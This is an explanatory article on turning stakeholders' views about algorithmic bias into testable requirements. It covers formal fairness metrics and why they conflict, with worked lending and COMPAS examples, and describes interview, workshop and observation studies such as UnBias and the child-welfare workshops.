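# Eliciting requirements for avoiding bias in algorithms from interviews and observation of users

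## What a bias-avoidance requirement is, and the formal definitions of fairness

Algorithms rank search results, select the news a person sees, score applicants for loans and estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. People who use these systems, or are assessed by them, sometimes object that the results are biased. Even if they are right, an engineer may not know what to change from the objection alone. The engineer also needs to know which results are wrong, for whom, compared with what, and how large a difference is too large. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a repaired system is less biased than the old one.

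In software engineering, a requirement states what a system must do or avoid, precisely enough that someone can check it. The aim "The lender must not discriminate against women" could be made more precise as "Among applicants who would repay, the approval rates of women and men must differ by no more than five percentage points." This is close to a requirement, but it leaves open how to tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

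Elicitation means finding out what stakeholders need or expect from a system by asking them, watching them or giving them tasks. Stakeholders are all the people who use, run or build the system or are affected by it. Much of the material from elicitation is transcripts, which researchers often sort by thematic analysis, in which they label passages and group the labels into recurring themes. Decision subjects are the stakeholders the algorithm makes decisions about, and they may not be users. For example, a loan applicant may never see the software that shows their score to a bank clerk.

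*Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) describes Value Sensitive Design, a method from the mid-1990s for building chosen values into technology. Its practitioners identify direct stakeholders and indirect ones, who never use the system themselves. They study both groups through surveys, interviews, experiments and observation, and examine which values a given design helps or hinders. Observation is useful alongside interviews because what people say they do can differ from what they do.

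Batya Friedman, whose work shaped that method, and Helen Nissenbaum gave an early definition of bias in 1996. As Simon and colleagues quote it, computer systems are biased if they "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". A system discriminates in this sense if it denies people a good or assigns them a bad outcome on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A random fault that refuses one applicant is not bias, because it is not systematic. Refusing people who cannot repay is not bias either, provided one accepts inability to repay as a reasonable ground. Someone therefore has to make a moral judgement about which grounds are acceptable before a tester can look for bias.

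Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers' attitudes, technical bias from the limits of the tools, and emergent bias from use, when knowledge or values change or when the actual users differ from those the designers had in mind. Because of emergent bias, a requirement that was right at launch can go out of date. Current usage is broader. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, counts inaccurate or otherwise disparate performance linked to race, gender or other attributes as bias, so a system can be biased because it works worse for some people, whatever its decisions are based on.

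### Starting from users

UnBias, a British project that ran from September 2016 to December 2018, tried to make users' own sense of bias the starting point for design. It was funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and included researchers from the universities of Nottingham, Oxford and Edinburgh. They studied common internet services such as search engines, social media filters and recommender systems, which suggest films, products or posts. UnBias' *Our Mission* argued that no algorithm is neutral, because the people who make it make choices that affect its results. Services nevertheless tell users almost nothing about those choices and expect their trust. The team doubted that publishing the code would help much, since most users could not read it.

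One of the UnBias project's four work packages, led from Oxford, set out to derive design requirements from interviews and observation, so that algorithms would meet users' subjective criteria for avoiding bias. The other three held "youth juries" with teenagers, ran design workshops and dealt with policy. The Oxford team's published plan treated browsing as an activity that calls for sense-making, the practical reasoning by which users interpret what a system shows them. For example, someone who skips the top search result because it looks like an advertisement might struggle to state the rule behind that choice. The team therefore planned to observe users as well as interview them.

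The plan also included an "ethicon", at which computer scientists, engineers, ethicists and social scientists would write and justify an algorithm's specification together. The researchers would film the event and study how the participants put fairness into words. Across all this work, they hoped to show fairness as "practical action and accomplishment" rather than an abstract principle. On this account, people work out whether a result is acceptable as they go, based on what they want at that moment and what they believe about the platform, rather than applying a definition they already have. A researcher who wants to know what fairness means to them therefore has to study that activity.

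One of the project's posters, UnBias (2016), offered a candidate definition of algorithmic fairness as a context-dependent evaluation of an algorithm's processes or outcomes against social and cultural values. It also recorded the objection that algorithms are only tools and that fairness depends on the people who use them. A second poster, UnBias (2017), included in its list of criteria the point that a user's experience of fairness depends on the user's objectives at the time, and gave this as a reason to let users tune the data and the algorithm.

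According to UnBias, the Edinburgh researchers planned to start by defining fairness through calculated measures of individual and collective benefit, then revise those measures in workshops with users. They expected different users to favour different biases, so they did not expect to end with one fair algorithm for everybody.

A test needs a fixed pass mark, so it is hard to write one for a judgement that changes with the user's purpose. Requirements about what to avoid may be easier to write. UnBias (2018) reported at the end of the project that participants found it much easier to say what was unfair than what was fair.

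### Definitions that a program can check

Computer scientists have mostly written definitions of fairness that a program can check against a record of decisions. Most of these definitions concern outcome fairness, which is the fairness of the decisions a system produces. Procedural fairness is the fairness of how the system reaches those decisions, including which features it uses. A feature is any recorded fact about a person, such as income or postcode. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) report in *I think this is fair* that 109 metrics have been proposed for outcome fairness, with more than 20 in wide use, while procedural fairness has few standard metrics. They also distinguish interactional fairness, which concerns whether people understand the information a system gives them and feel respected.

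A fairness metric is a formula that measures how far a system departs from a formal definition of fairness. Many metrics compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination. For a lender, let G be the applicant's group, let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay, and let D = 1 mean that the system approves the loan. P(D = 1 | G = a) is then the probability that the system approves an applicant from group a. Five definitions of fairness between groups follow.

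- Demographic parity: groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate. P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b).
- Conditional statistical parity: groups receive it at the same rate once one matches people on features accepted as relevant, such as the size of the loan. With L for those features, P(D = 1 | L = l, G = a) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = b) for every value l.
- Equal opportunity: qualified people in each group have the same chance of the favourable decision. P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).
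- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and unqualified people in each group also have the same chance of the favourable decision. The additional condition is P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b).
- Predictive parity: a favourable decision is equally reliable in each group, so that the same share of approved applicants repay. P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b).

Demographic parity is the easiest to check because it doesn't require knowing who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, where they raised two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and the same percentage of unqualified people in the other, which can happen without malice when the lender has little data on the second group. Demographic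 parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, whereas equalized odds always permits one.

But equalized odds relies on the recorded outcome Y, which may itself be unjust. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that predicts crime from arrests. Police arrest more people where they patrol more heavily, so arrest records partly measure policing, and equal opportunity computed from these records does not remove the unfairness.

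Equal rates for groups can also go with bad treatment of individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that any two people who are similar for the task at hand should be treated similarly, the idea behind the metric now known as consistency: similar individuals receive similar decisions. In their formula, M(x) stands for the probabilities of the possible decisions about person x, and d(x, y) for the distance between two people, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1. A system is fair if

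distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair. For a yes-or-no loan decision, two applicants at distance 0.05 may have chances of approval that differ by at most five percentage points. Nearly all the difficulty lies in d. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Fifteen years on, Luo and colleagues still list the lack of a generally usable measure of similarity as a reason why experts seldom assess individual fairness in high-stakes settings.

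Counterfactual fairness makes a different comparison, between a person and the same person in an imagined world. A person's decision should be the same had their protected attribute been different. If D(b) is the decision that a member of group a would have received as a member of group b, and X stands for the person's other features, Kusner and colleagues require that

P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(D(b) = 1 | X = x, G = a).

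An analyst needs a causal model to compute the right-hand side, meaning a set of explicit assumptions about which facts influence which others. The analyst uses the person's record to infer the background factors that the protected attribute does not influence, then changes the attribute and recalculates everything that depends on it.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Suppose that aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars, and that members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who charges more for red cars will overcharge that group, even if it follows fairness through unawareness, the rule that the system is not given the protected attribute. Colour acts as a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. In a simple linear version of the example, Kusner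 and colleagues show that adding race to the calculation removes the unfairness, because the insurer can then separate the preference for red cars from aggressive driving. A requirement never to use race would rule out this correction and leave the overcharge in place.

Two teams could report test results for "counterfactual fairness" and have tested different things, because definitions of the term differ. Luo and colleagues describe it as an unchanged decision when the protected features change and all other features stay the same. That check is easy to run and needs no causal model, but the insurer would pass it, because changing the race on the form while leaving the car red does not change the price. Under the 2017 definition, the car's colour may change along with the race, and the insurer fails.

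An analyst can check the group definitions (demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity) using only the counts of people by group, decision and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious, and prove that they give the same result for situations that have different causes but produce the same counts. Some complaints do not involve comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative accounts of fairness from accounts on which an algorithm is unfair because it is inaccurate or its workings are obscure. For example, an applicant who objects that nobody can explain a refusal has a grievance even if the lender refuses everyone in the same way.

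### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose a lender receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and everyone knows afterwards who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Applicants who would not repay | 40 | 70 |
| Approved, among those who would not repay | 4 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
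| Approved in total | 52 (52%) | 31 (31%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 92% | 77% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, because an applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in either group, and one who would not has a 10% chance. Demographic parity fails, since the lender approves 52% of group A and 31% of group B. Predictive parity also fails, since loans to group B default almost three times as often as loans to group A. Both fail because group B contains more people who would not repay, not because the lender made a mistake. At the same 10% rate, the lender approves 7 such applicants in group B and 4 in group A, and at the same 80% rate it approves fewer applicants there who would repay.

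The lender can fix either failure, but each fix causes another problem. If the lender could identify and refuse five of the seven bad risks in group B, it would be left with 26 loans, of which 24 are good, a rate of 92% that matches group A. But then 3% of group B's non-payers would get a loan, compared with 10% of group A's, which violates equalized odds. To reach demographic parity by raising group B's approvals to 52, the lender would have to find 21 more borrowers. Only six of those it refused would repay, so at least 15 of the new loans would fail, and at most 58% of group B's loans would be good. Cutting group A's approvals to 31 instead would mean refusing at least 29 people who would have repaid.

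Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no cleverer system could escape the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity. In the lender's terms, let p be the share of a group who would repay (its base rate), PPV the share of approved applicants who repay, FPR the share of non-payers whom the lender approves, and FNR the share of good payers whom it refuses. Then, for any system,

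FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation follows from counting approvals. Good approvals make up a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of all applicants. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of bad approvals for each good one, gives the bad approvals as a fraction of all applicants. Dividing by 1 − p then gives them as a fraction of the non-payers, which is the FPR. The FPR is 1.5 × 4/48 × 0.8 = 0.10 for group A and 3/7 × 7/24 × 0.8 = 0.10 for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different p, their FPRs must differ, unless the system approves no bad risks or no good ones.

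The equation settled part of a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A "positive" prediction here means high risk, so a false positive harms the defendant. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk label was equally predictive for both groups. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova found recorded reoffending rates of 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants, and confirmed both the unequal error rates and, at the cut-offs in dispute, the predictive parity. With base rates that far apart, predictive parity entailed unequal error rates. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so requiring unawareness would have changed nothing.

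Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three requirements for scores that express a probability. First, a score must match the actual rate of positive outcomes in each group, so that about 30% of the people scored 0.3 turn out positive in both. Second, people who turn out positive must have the same average score in each group. Third, the same must be true of people who turn out negative. Scores can meet all three requirements only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and can approximately meet them only if one of those conditions approximately holds. The proof applies whether people or software assign the scores.

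*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the effect of using different cut-offs to even out error rates between two groups. Their base rates are 50% and 30%, and a given score means the same probability in both. With a common cut-off of 0.50, the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false-positive rate to 26.9% and roughly evens out the false-negative rates too. A person who scores 0.40 is then labelled positive in the second group but negative in the first, and by Chouldechova's equation the share of correct positive labels in the second group falls from 68.5% to about 54%.

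No system can satisfy every definition in such cases, so someone has to choose, and philosophers disagree about how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions. Brian Hedden (2021) argues that sameness of meaning is the only statistical measure necessary for fairness, since without it the same score would be different evidence for different groups. Lily Hu (2025) replies that a score can achieve this for a chosen pair of groups, but not for every group people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) instead treat the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group. The lender's system looks suspect by that measure even though it satisfies equalized odds, because it makes 4 wrong approvals to 12 wrong refusals in group A and 7 to 6 in group B.

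Kusner and colleagues think the conflict is no longer a serious problem if decisions use only factors that the protected attribute does not influence, though this requires people to agree on a causal model. Others doubt that formulas capture fairness. Chouldechova, whose equation helped establish the conflict, calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

A complete requirement needs a fairness criterion, which combines a metric or rule with the people or features it applies to and, where needed, a fairness threshold, the largest accepted departure from the metric's ideal value. Luo and colleagues cite two common thresholds: the lower approval rate must be at least 80% of the higher, or the groups may differ by up to ten percentage points. The lender above fails both on demographic parity, with a ratio of 60% and a gap of 21 points. On predictive parity it passes the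 80% test but fails the ten-point test, and on equalized odds it passes both. Whether the same 200 decisions are acceptable therefore depends on the metric and threshold in the specification. Luo and colleagues find that AI experts usually write this part of the specification and tend to pick metrics that are popular and easy to implement, while decision subjects have almost no effective way to take part.

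## Interviews and group discussions about unfair algorithms

The simplest way to involve decision subjects in the specification is to ask them what they object to. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares topics and questions but can change their order and follow up on the answers. In a group discussion, a facilitator does the same with several people at once, who also question each other. Both methods produce hours of talk, and the researcher needs several more steps to turn it into something a tester could use.

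### From talk to candidate requirements

Most people have no ready opinion about algorithmic fairness, so researchers usually begin with a concrete case. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed 19 people in a British city fifteen invented cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. In one, an insurer sets prices using a sensor in the car. Sarah, who is 35, has driven for 17 years and has had one accident, which was not her fault. She breaks the speed limit about once every two months and does a fifth of her driving at night. The computer does not offer her the cheapest premium, and the insurer explains this by describing Claire, a similar customer who had an accident within the following year.

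Participants rated their agreement with five statements about each case: that they agreed with the decision, that they understood the process, that the factors were appropriate, that the process was fair and that the person deserved the outcome. The researchers added the first statement after trial runs in which people had treated the questions about justice as asking whether they agreed with the decision. Participants thought aloud as they answered.

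The team transcribed the recordings for thematic analysis. Three researchers separately developed labels for passages, agreed on a single set and then relabelled all the transcripts. Working separately at first limits the influence of any one person's expectations on the analysis. One participant said, "You don't choose where you're born, you don't choose your gender." Another thought that a woman did not deserve her outcome because she had not caused it by making a poor decision. The team grouped such remarks under "actionability", which covers whether the person could have acted differently.

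Binns and colleagues reported themes, and an analyst would still have to turn each one into a rule, such as "The premium must not depend on anything the driver cannot change." That rule goes beyond what anyone said, and the transcripts contain evidence against it. One participant accepted that a young man was refused cheap insurance because young men have more accidents, although he cannot change his age or sex. The rule is therefore only a candidate requirement, and the analyst should record who supports it and who does not.

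The analyst then takes the candidate requirements back to the participants. After one UnBias workshop, the organisers sent their report to all attendees to approve or amend before publication. But people can approve a summary without noticing what it would do in practice. A stricter check is to ask them about a decision that follows from a requirement, such as whether a 19-year-old and a 50-year-old with the same driving record should pay the same premium. Interviews with developers can show which of the remaining requirements a team could build. Critics call consultation token if nobody acts on the results, though interviews at a food-donation charity did inform a working system.

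### What participants objected to

Woodruff, Fox and colleagues (2018), in *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, sought out people whom biased systems are likely to harm. In 2016 they held five workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area with 44 adults, recruiting three groups by race or ethnicity (Black, mixed-race or Hispanic) and two by low income and limited education. Each workshop lasted five hours and covered three cases. In the first, a newspaper's website showed advertisements for high-paying jobs to a man and for low-wage work to a woman. In the second, a search engine suggested terms that seemed to stereotype Black men and children as criminals. In the third, a restaurant review and map app left out businesses in neighbourhoods with high crime rates. Participants discussed each case briefly, spent ten minutes alone working out what they would do if they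 were in charge at the company, and then compared ideas. The researchers later interviewed 11 of them for about an hour each.

People in both studies objected to being judged by what others had done. The title of Binns and colleagues' paper comes from a participant who made this complaint about a refused promotion. In the American workshops, participants thought it very unfair to personalise advertisements using the online behaviour of people with similar characteristics. Satisfying the group metrics does not resolve this objection, because a lender that satisfies equalized odds still predicts what an applicant will do from other people's records. A requirement that resolved it might limit the evidence to the applicant's own record. At least one of Binns and colleagues' participants was comfortable with that and agreed with refusing a loan to someone who already had debts.

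Other comments suggest requirements for procedure. One participant approved of a loan refusal because the message included what would have changed the result, such as an extra £2,000 of income. A tester could check that every refusal includes this information. Participants also objected to having no chance to negotiate, and one called the system "rude". Binns and colleagues had dropped their questions about respectful treatment because people in the trial runs found them hard to apply to a computer, but participants raised the matter themselves. By 2026, Luo and colleagues listed interactional fairness as a separate type.

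Participants in Woodruff and colleagues' study cared deeply about results they could see, especially demeaning portrayals of their own communities. Many proposed that a search engine should not suggest negative information about individuals, particularly minors. This proposal is close to a requirement, but "negative" still has to be defined. Some felt that a search suggestion looked like the company's own message. Most thought companies should act even if the prejudice came from other users' searches, though a few thought free speech or the lack of a workable technique excused companies from acting.

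The workshops were less useful for setting a numerical threshold for fairness. Participants mostly regarded small statistical disparities as natural and impossible to fix, whereas researchers have argued that small differences can add up to large ones over many decisions. A threshold taken from these conversations might therefore be looser than participants would accept if they saw the accumulated effect. Participants also rarely or never mentioned some of the causes of bias that engineers look for, such as training data that lacks diversity. They more often blamed programmers' backgrounds, the prejudices of other users and the news media. The workshops are therefore better evidence of which harms to prevent than of how to prevent them.

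### Distrust of the institution

A fairer algorithm may not reassure people who distrust the institution that uses it. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reported on workshops about algorithms in child welfare services, which investigate possible abuse or neglect and can remove children from their families. The 83 participants included families involved with the system, agency employees and service providers. The New Zealand group Toi Āria, which helped to run the workshops in the United States in 2018, explains the method in *The Comfort Board*. The board lies on the floor, with trust along one axis and benefit along the other. A facilitator reads out a scenario, and people stand at the spot that matches how comfortable they feel. The group can then discuss where people stood.

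Brown and colleagues found that general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to people's low comfort with algorithms. If so, equal error rates would not satisfy them. In an example from Chouldechova's later talk, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (2020), participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But the statement that such mothers had a one-in-five chance of having their child removed sounded to them like a threat, and they wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool in this context.

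An analyst could draw two opposite requirements from that last reaction, either to offer the visits without using a risk score or to use the score without disclosing it. Brown and colleagues recommended greater transparency, which counts against hiding the score, but an analyst would need to ask a follow-up question to learn whether participants objected to the score itself or to how a mother would hear of it.

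Later papers stress different sides of this research. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of algorithms. It also notes that government databases may hold more information about poor families and communities of colour, which could put them at a disadvantage when an algorithm scores them. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) emphasises that Brown and colleagues' participants disliked decisions centred on families' deficits. The home-visit example shows how the same people could hold both views.

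For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), researchers held seven workshops with 35 people who worked in child protective services or were personally affected by them, and asked what they thought of data-driven technologies in the system. The paper also mentions that parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, blocked an algorithm for assessing which children were at risk of involvement with the juvenile justice system. If an interviewer offers only different versions of a tool, participants may never get to propose a requirement that it not be built.

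### Three requirements from one complaint

In the UnBias youth juries, people aged 13 to 17 discussed internet services in groups. UnBias reported that some jurors found personalised recommendations useful for music and entertainment but worried about personalised news. About 94% of jurors suggested some way to make the internet better for young people, and 84% wanted more control over their personal data. Only 45% agreed that anyone would listen to young people about the internet they want.

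Some of the jurors' complaints were about accuracy. One juror, who chose films for their own sake, objected to recommendations based on the actors in them. Another complaint was closer to bias: if a search for "Trump" returned only negative or only positive articles, "that's wrong I think". An engineer could derive at least three requirements from this remark.

- Balance: at least three of the first ten articles must favour Trump and at least three must criticise him.
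- Proportion: the share of favourable articles in the first ten must be within 15 percentage points of their share among all recent news articles that match the search.
- Same results: two people who make the same search at the same time in the same country must get the same articles, whatever they have clicked on before.

Suppose that, ignoring neutral ones, 80% of recent articles are critical and 20% are favourable. Almost every page of results then meets some of the three requirements but not others.

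| First ten articles | Balance | Proportion | Same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 8 critical, 2 favourable | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone gets 5 critical, 5 favourable | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Everyone gets 10 critical | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Some get 7 critical and 3 favourable, others the reverse | Passes | Fails for the second group | Fails |

To choose between them, the interviewer could first ask the juror, "Suppose everybody who searches for Trump today gets the same ten critical articles. Is that still wrong?" If the juror no longer objects, the complaint was about personalisation, and the third requirement fits. If the juror still objects, the interviewer might then ask, "Suppose four out of five articles published this week criticise him. Is a page with eight critical articles and two favourable ones fair?" A yes supports proportion and a no supports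 balance. A juror might also want two of the requirements together.

The interviewer should ask more questions to settle the details. Would nine to one be acceptable? Does the rule also cover footballers or vaccines? May users who ask for criticism get only criticism? Who decides whether an article is favourable? What should happen if the favourable articles are false? Many of Woodruff and colleagues' participants wanted search engines to show proven facts instead of opinions, and someone with that view might reject all three requirements.

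The group metrics compare how a system treats groups of people, whereas balance and proportion compare how it treats articles. Only the third requirement compares how it treats users, much as consistency does. An engineer who took "bias" to mean a lack of demographic parity would have tested for something the juror never mentioned.

### A definition put to stakeholders

UnBias also asked professionals to work on a general definition. Koene, Webb and Patel (2017), in *Summary report of outcomes 1st UnBias Stakeholder workshop*, describe a meeting in London of people from universities, schools, charities and companies. Before it, participants filled in a questionnaire on their own, so that the organisers could see what each person thought before the group had any influence. It presented the project's candidate definition of fairness as a context-dependent evaluation, with four examples of what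 to evaluate:

- the gap between the best and worst outcomes
- the sum of all outcomes
- the worst case
- whether the algorithm treats everyone equally, without prejudice or advantage from factors irrelevant to the task.

Most participants rated this as good or as a reasonable starting point. One called it "way off", objecting that algorithms are only tools. Some of the others' additions concerned social values, namely that unequal outcomes can be acceptable if they result from lifestyle choices people control, and that ethical precautions matter more than accuracy. Others were calls for independent evaluation and for monitoring over time. The largest group concerned users' control, including explanations they can understand, limits on data collection, a way to appeal, and a way to switch off any algorithm the service does not need.

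A tester could check for an off switch or an appeal procedure fairly easily, but could not test an algorithm against "Ethical precautions are more important than higher accuracy" until someone stated which precautions to take and how much accuracy to give up. Some of the additions would also have drawbacks. One participant wanted users to be free to explore an algorithm's effects even if this made the algorithm easier to manipulate.

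Participants were asked in the questionnaire to think as designers, and one recommendation was to include sensitive information in training and test data, because otherwise nobody could detect discrimination. A team that follows fairness through unawareness can do this for the test data but not for the data the system uses. The discussion of search engines also showed that a specification could miss some hidden content if its censorship rules deal with removal, because a very low ranking can hide an article almost as effectively.

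Koene and colleagues noted that the definition suits services such as search, where the algorithm can look for the best result for each user separately. Agreement is harder to reach when one person's gain is another's loss.

### Sharing out university courses

In *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of 'Fairer' Algorithms*, Webb, Davoust and colleagues asked people to choose between five algorithms for allocating a limited number of places to students. The UnBias project had run the study by October 2018. In the first scenario, 48 computer science students must each take one course outside their subject, worth 5% of the year's credit. Ten courses have exactly 48 places between them. Each student rates every course from 1 (very unhappy to get it) to 7 (very happy), and one of the five algorithms assigns the places.

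1. Priority by grade: students choose in order of their grades, and the last ones take what remains.
2. Efficiency: the algorithm maximises the sum of the ratings that students give to the courses they receive.
3. Maximin: it maximises the lowest rating that any student has to accept.
4. Efficiency weighted by grade: it maximises the same sum as efficiency, but the ratings of students with better grades count for more.
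5. Maximin weighted by grade: it first finds the best possible lowest rating, as maximin does, then maximises the weighted sum without letting anyone fall below that level.

An example shows how the first three differ. Suppose three students compete for photography, film studies and Latin, which have one place each. The student with the best grades rates the courses 7, 6 and 4, the middle student rates them 7, 3 and 1, and the student with the lowest grades rates them 5, 4 and 3.

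| Algorithm | Best grades | Middle grades | Lowest grades | Sum | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority by grade | Photography (7) | Film studies (3) | Latin (3) | 13 | 3 |
| Efficiency | Film studies (6) | Photography (7) | Latin (3) | 16 | 3 |
| Maximin | Latin (4) | Photography (7) | Film studies (4) | 15 | 4 |

Compared with efficiency, maximin improves the worst result by one point and costs the student with the best grades two.

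The second scenario was the same except that medical students were competing for specialisms such as oncology, which would largely determine their careers. Participants saw graphs of how likely each algorithm was to give a student a course with each rating from 1 to 7. For each scenario, they chose the algorithms they most and least preferred and gave their reasons. Of the 106 people who filled in the questionnaire, 72 did so online and 34 did so in three focus groups, two in Austria and one in Britain, before discussing it.

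When participants chose their preferred algorithm, 77% of the choices went to the two maximin algorithms, which protect the worst-off student. The two efficiency algorithms received 17%, which leaves about 6% for priority by grade. More than 60% of participants chose only maximin algorithms in both scenarios. But the group reached no consensus, and long discussions did not bring participants closer to agreement. Participants were about evenly split over whether grades should count at all.

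When the stakes rose, preferences shifted clearly towards students with high grades, though many people kept the same preference and a few shifted the other way. Some argued that doctors' aptitude affects the health of the whole population. Another participant thought that the lasting effect on students' careers made it even more important to protect the worst-off. Combined support for the two maximin algorithms did not clearly change between the scenarios.

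Participants gave many reasons that came from outside the scenario. The Austrian groups mostly disliked using grades and linked this dislike to their school system's principle of leaving no one behind. Several participants argued that grades partly reflect class and wealth, so rewarding them deepens existing inequality. One participant noticed that students could manipulate four of the algorithms by rating one course 7 and all the others 1. A few rejected using any algorithm.

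The study provides a reasonable candidate requirement for this university, that no student may receive a course rated below the best achievable minimum. It does not settle whether grades should count, and averaging the answers would hide the disagreement. Webb and colleagues also warn against applying the preferences to other scenarios.

UnBias's finding that unfairness is easier to name than fairness came partly from this study. Participants found it easier to pick the algorithm they liked least, and often described their preferred one as the "least worst". Webb and colleagues therefore advise interviewers to ask what is unfair as well as what is fair. But according to UnBias, participants' choices of least preferred algorithm were spread across all five, so a requirement about what to avoid can be as controversial as one about what to achieve.

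### How the interview shapes the answers

Participants in an earlier version of the allocation study preferred a different algorithm. Webb, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm*, gave 39 people a real case in which 34 students each needed one coursework topic. Just over half of the selections were for the algorithm that maximised total satisfaction, an aim that few selections favoured in the later study. The two studies differed in their participants, their graphs and the other algorithms on offer, so it is unclear which difference changed the result. An analyst who had run only one of the studies could have confidently written a requirement that the other contradicts.

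Participants in the pilot chose their most and least preferred algorithms twice, first seeing only each algorithm's results and then, after a discussion, also reading how it worked. About 30% of their choices changed the second time. Eight people ended up preferring the algorithm they had originally liked least. The explanations or the other participants may have changed their minds, and the design cannot separate the two effects. Groups can also discourage questions. Webb and colleagues suspected that participants with technical backgrounds were less willing to admit in front of their peers that they did not understand something.

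Binns and colleagues measured a similar effect in two online experiments. In one, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation, or none, and the style made little difference to how just they found the decisions. In the other, 65 different people compared four styles for the same case. Here the style mattered more, and people tended to find decisions least just when the explanation cited a similar customer, like Claire in Sarah's case. An interviewer who shows several explanations side by side may therefore record a strong preference that a customer who receives only one would not have.

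Wording can also affect the answers. Woodruff and colleagues spoke of "algorithmic discrimination" because they thought people might take "fairness" to mean only equality, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers. The participants also knew that the workshops were held on Google's premises, and all the researchers were college-educated European Americans. During early trials of the Comfort Board, a Māori participant objected to questions framed around the individual, saying, "I don't see myself or my community in this." Facilitators now tell people that they may answer for themselves, their family, their community or the country. These perspectives could lead to different requirements, so the transcript should show which one each speaker took.

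Binns and colleagues used invented cases, and they point out that their participants had nothing at stake and could not appeal or ask for a human review. Only one of the 19 participants had ever lost a seat on an overbooked flight, and six had applied for a loan. Every case also ended badly for the person in it, so the interviews provide no evidence about unfair advantages, which the people who receive them may not notice.

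People cannot put everything they know into words, so some of it never reaches the transcript. One of Binns and colleagues' participants felt that a cut-off was "mean" but could not work out why it was there. Thinking aloud helps if people are reasoning consciously, as they do when a researcher asks them to judge a case, but ordinary browsing involves many quick judgements about what to skip. People asked about these judgements an hour later may have forgotten them or give a simple rule that they did not follow.

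## Observing people as they use algorithms

A researcher who watches people browse can see the quick judgements they make as they happen. Someone who says they always compare several search results may open the first one every time. Observation also uncovers workarounds, which bypass the official procedure, and rules that people follow without having put them into words. A recruiter might let through a candidate who misses the pass mark by one point and never mention it when a researcher interviews them, because it seems trivial or because the company forbids it.

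In a contextual inquiry, the researcher visits people at work and asks them to carry on as usual. If a worker ignores a score on the screen, the researcher immediately asks why, then offers an interpretation for the worker to correct, such as "So you don't use the score when you already know the family?" A visit usually takes a few hours, whereas an ethnography takes months or years. The ethnographer sits in on meetings, takes notes on dull days as well as eventful ones, interviews people and collects documents. The ethnographer then arranges the events chronologically to see what changed and who wanted the change.

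Researchers can also study what users write unprompted in posts and reviews. They usually find the material with keyword searches, label a sample by hand and train a program to label the rest.

### Watching people browse

Besides interviewing and observing users in its first year, UnBias planned near-natural experiments to see how people's sense-making affects their outcomes. In the second year, the researchers intended to observe people again and run double-blind comparisons, in which neither the participant nor the experimenter knows which version is which.

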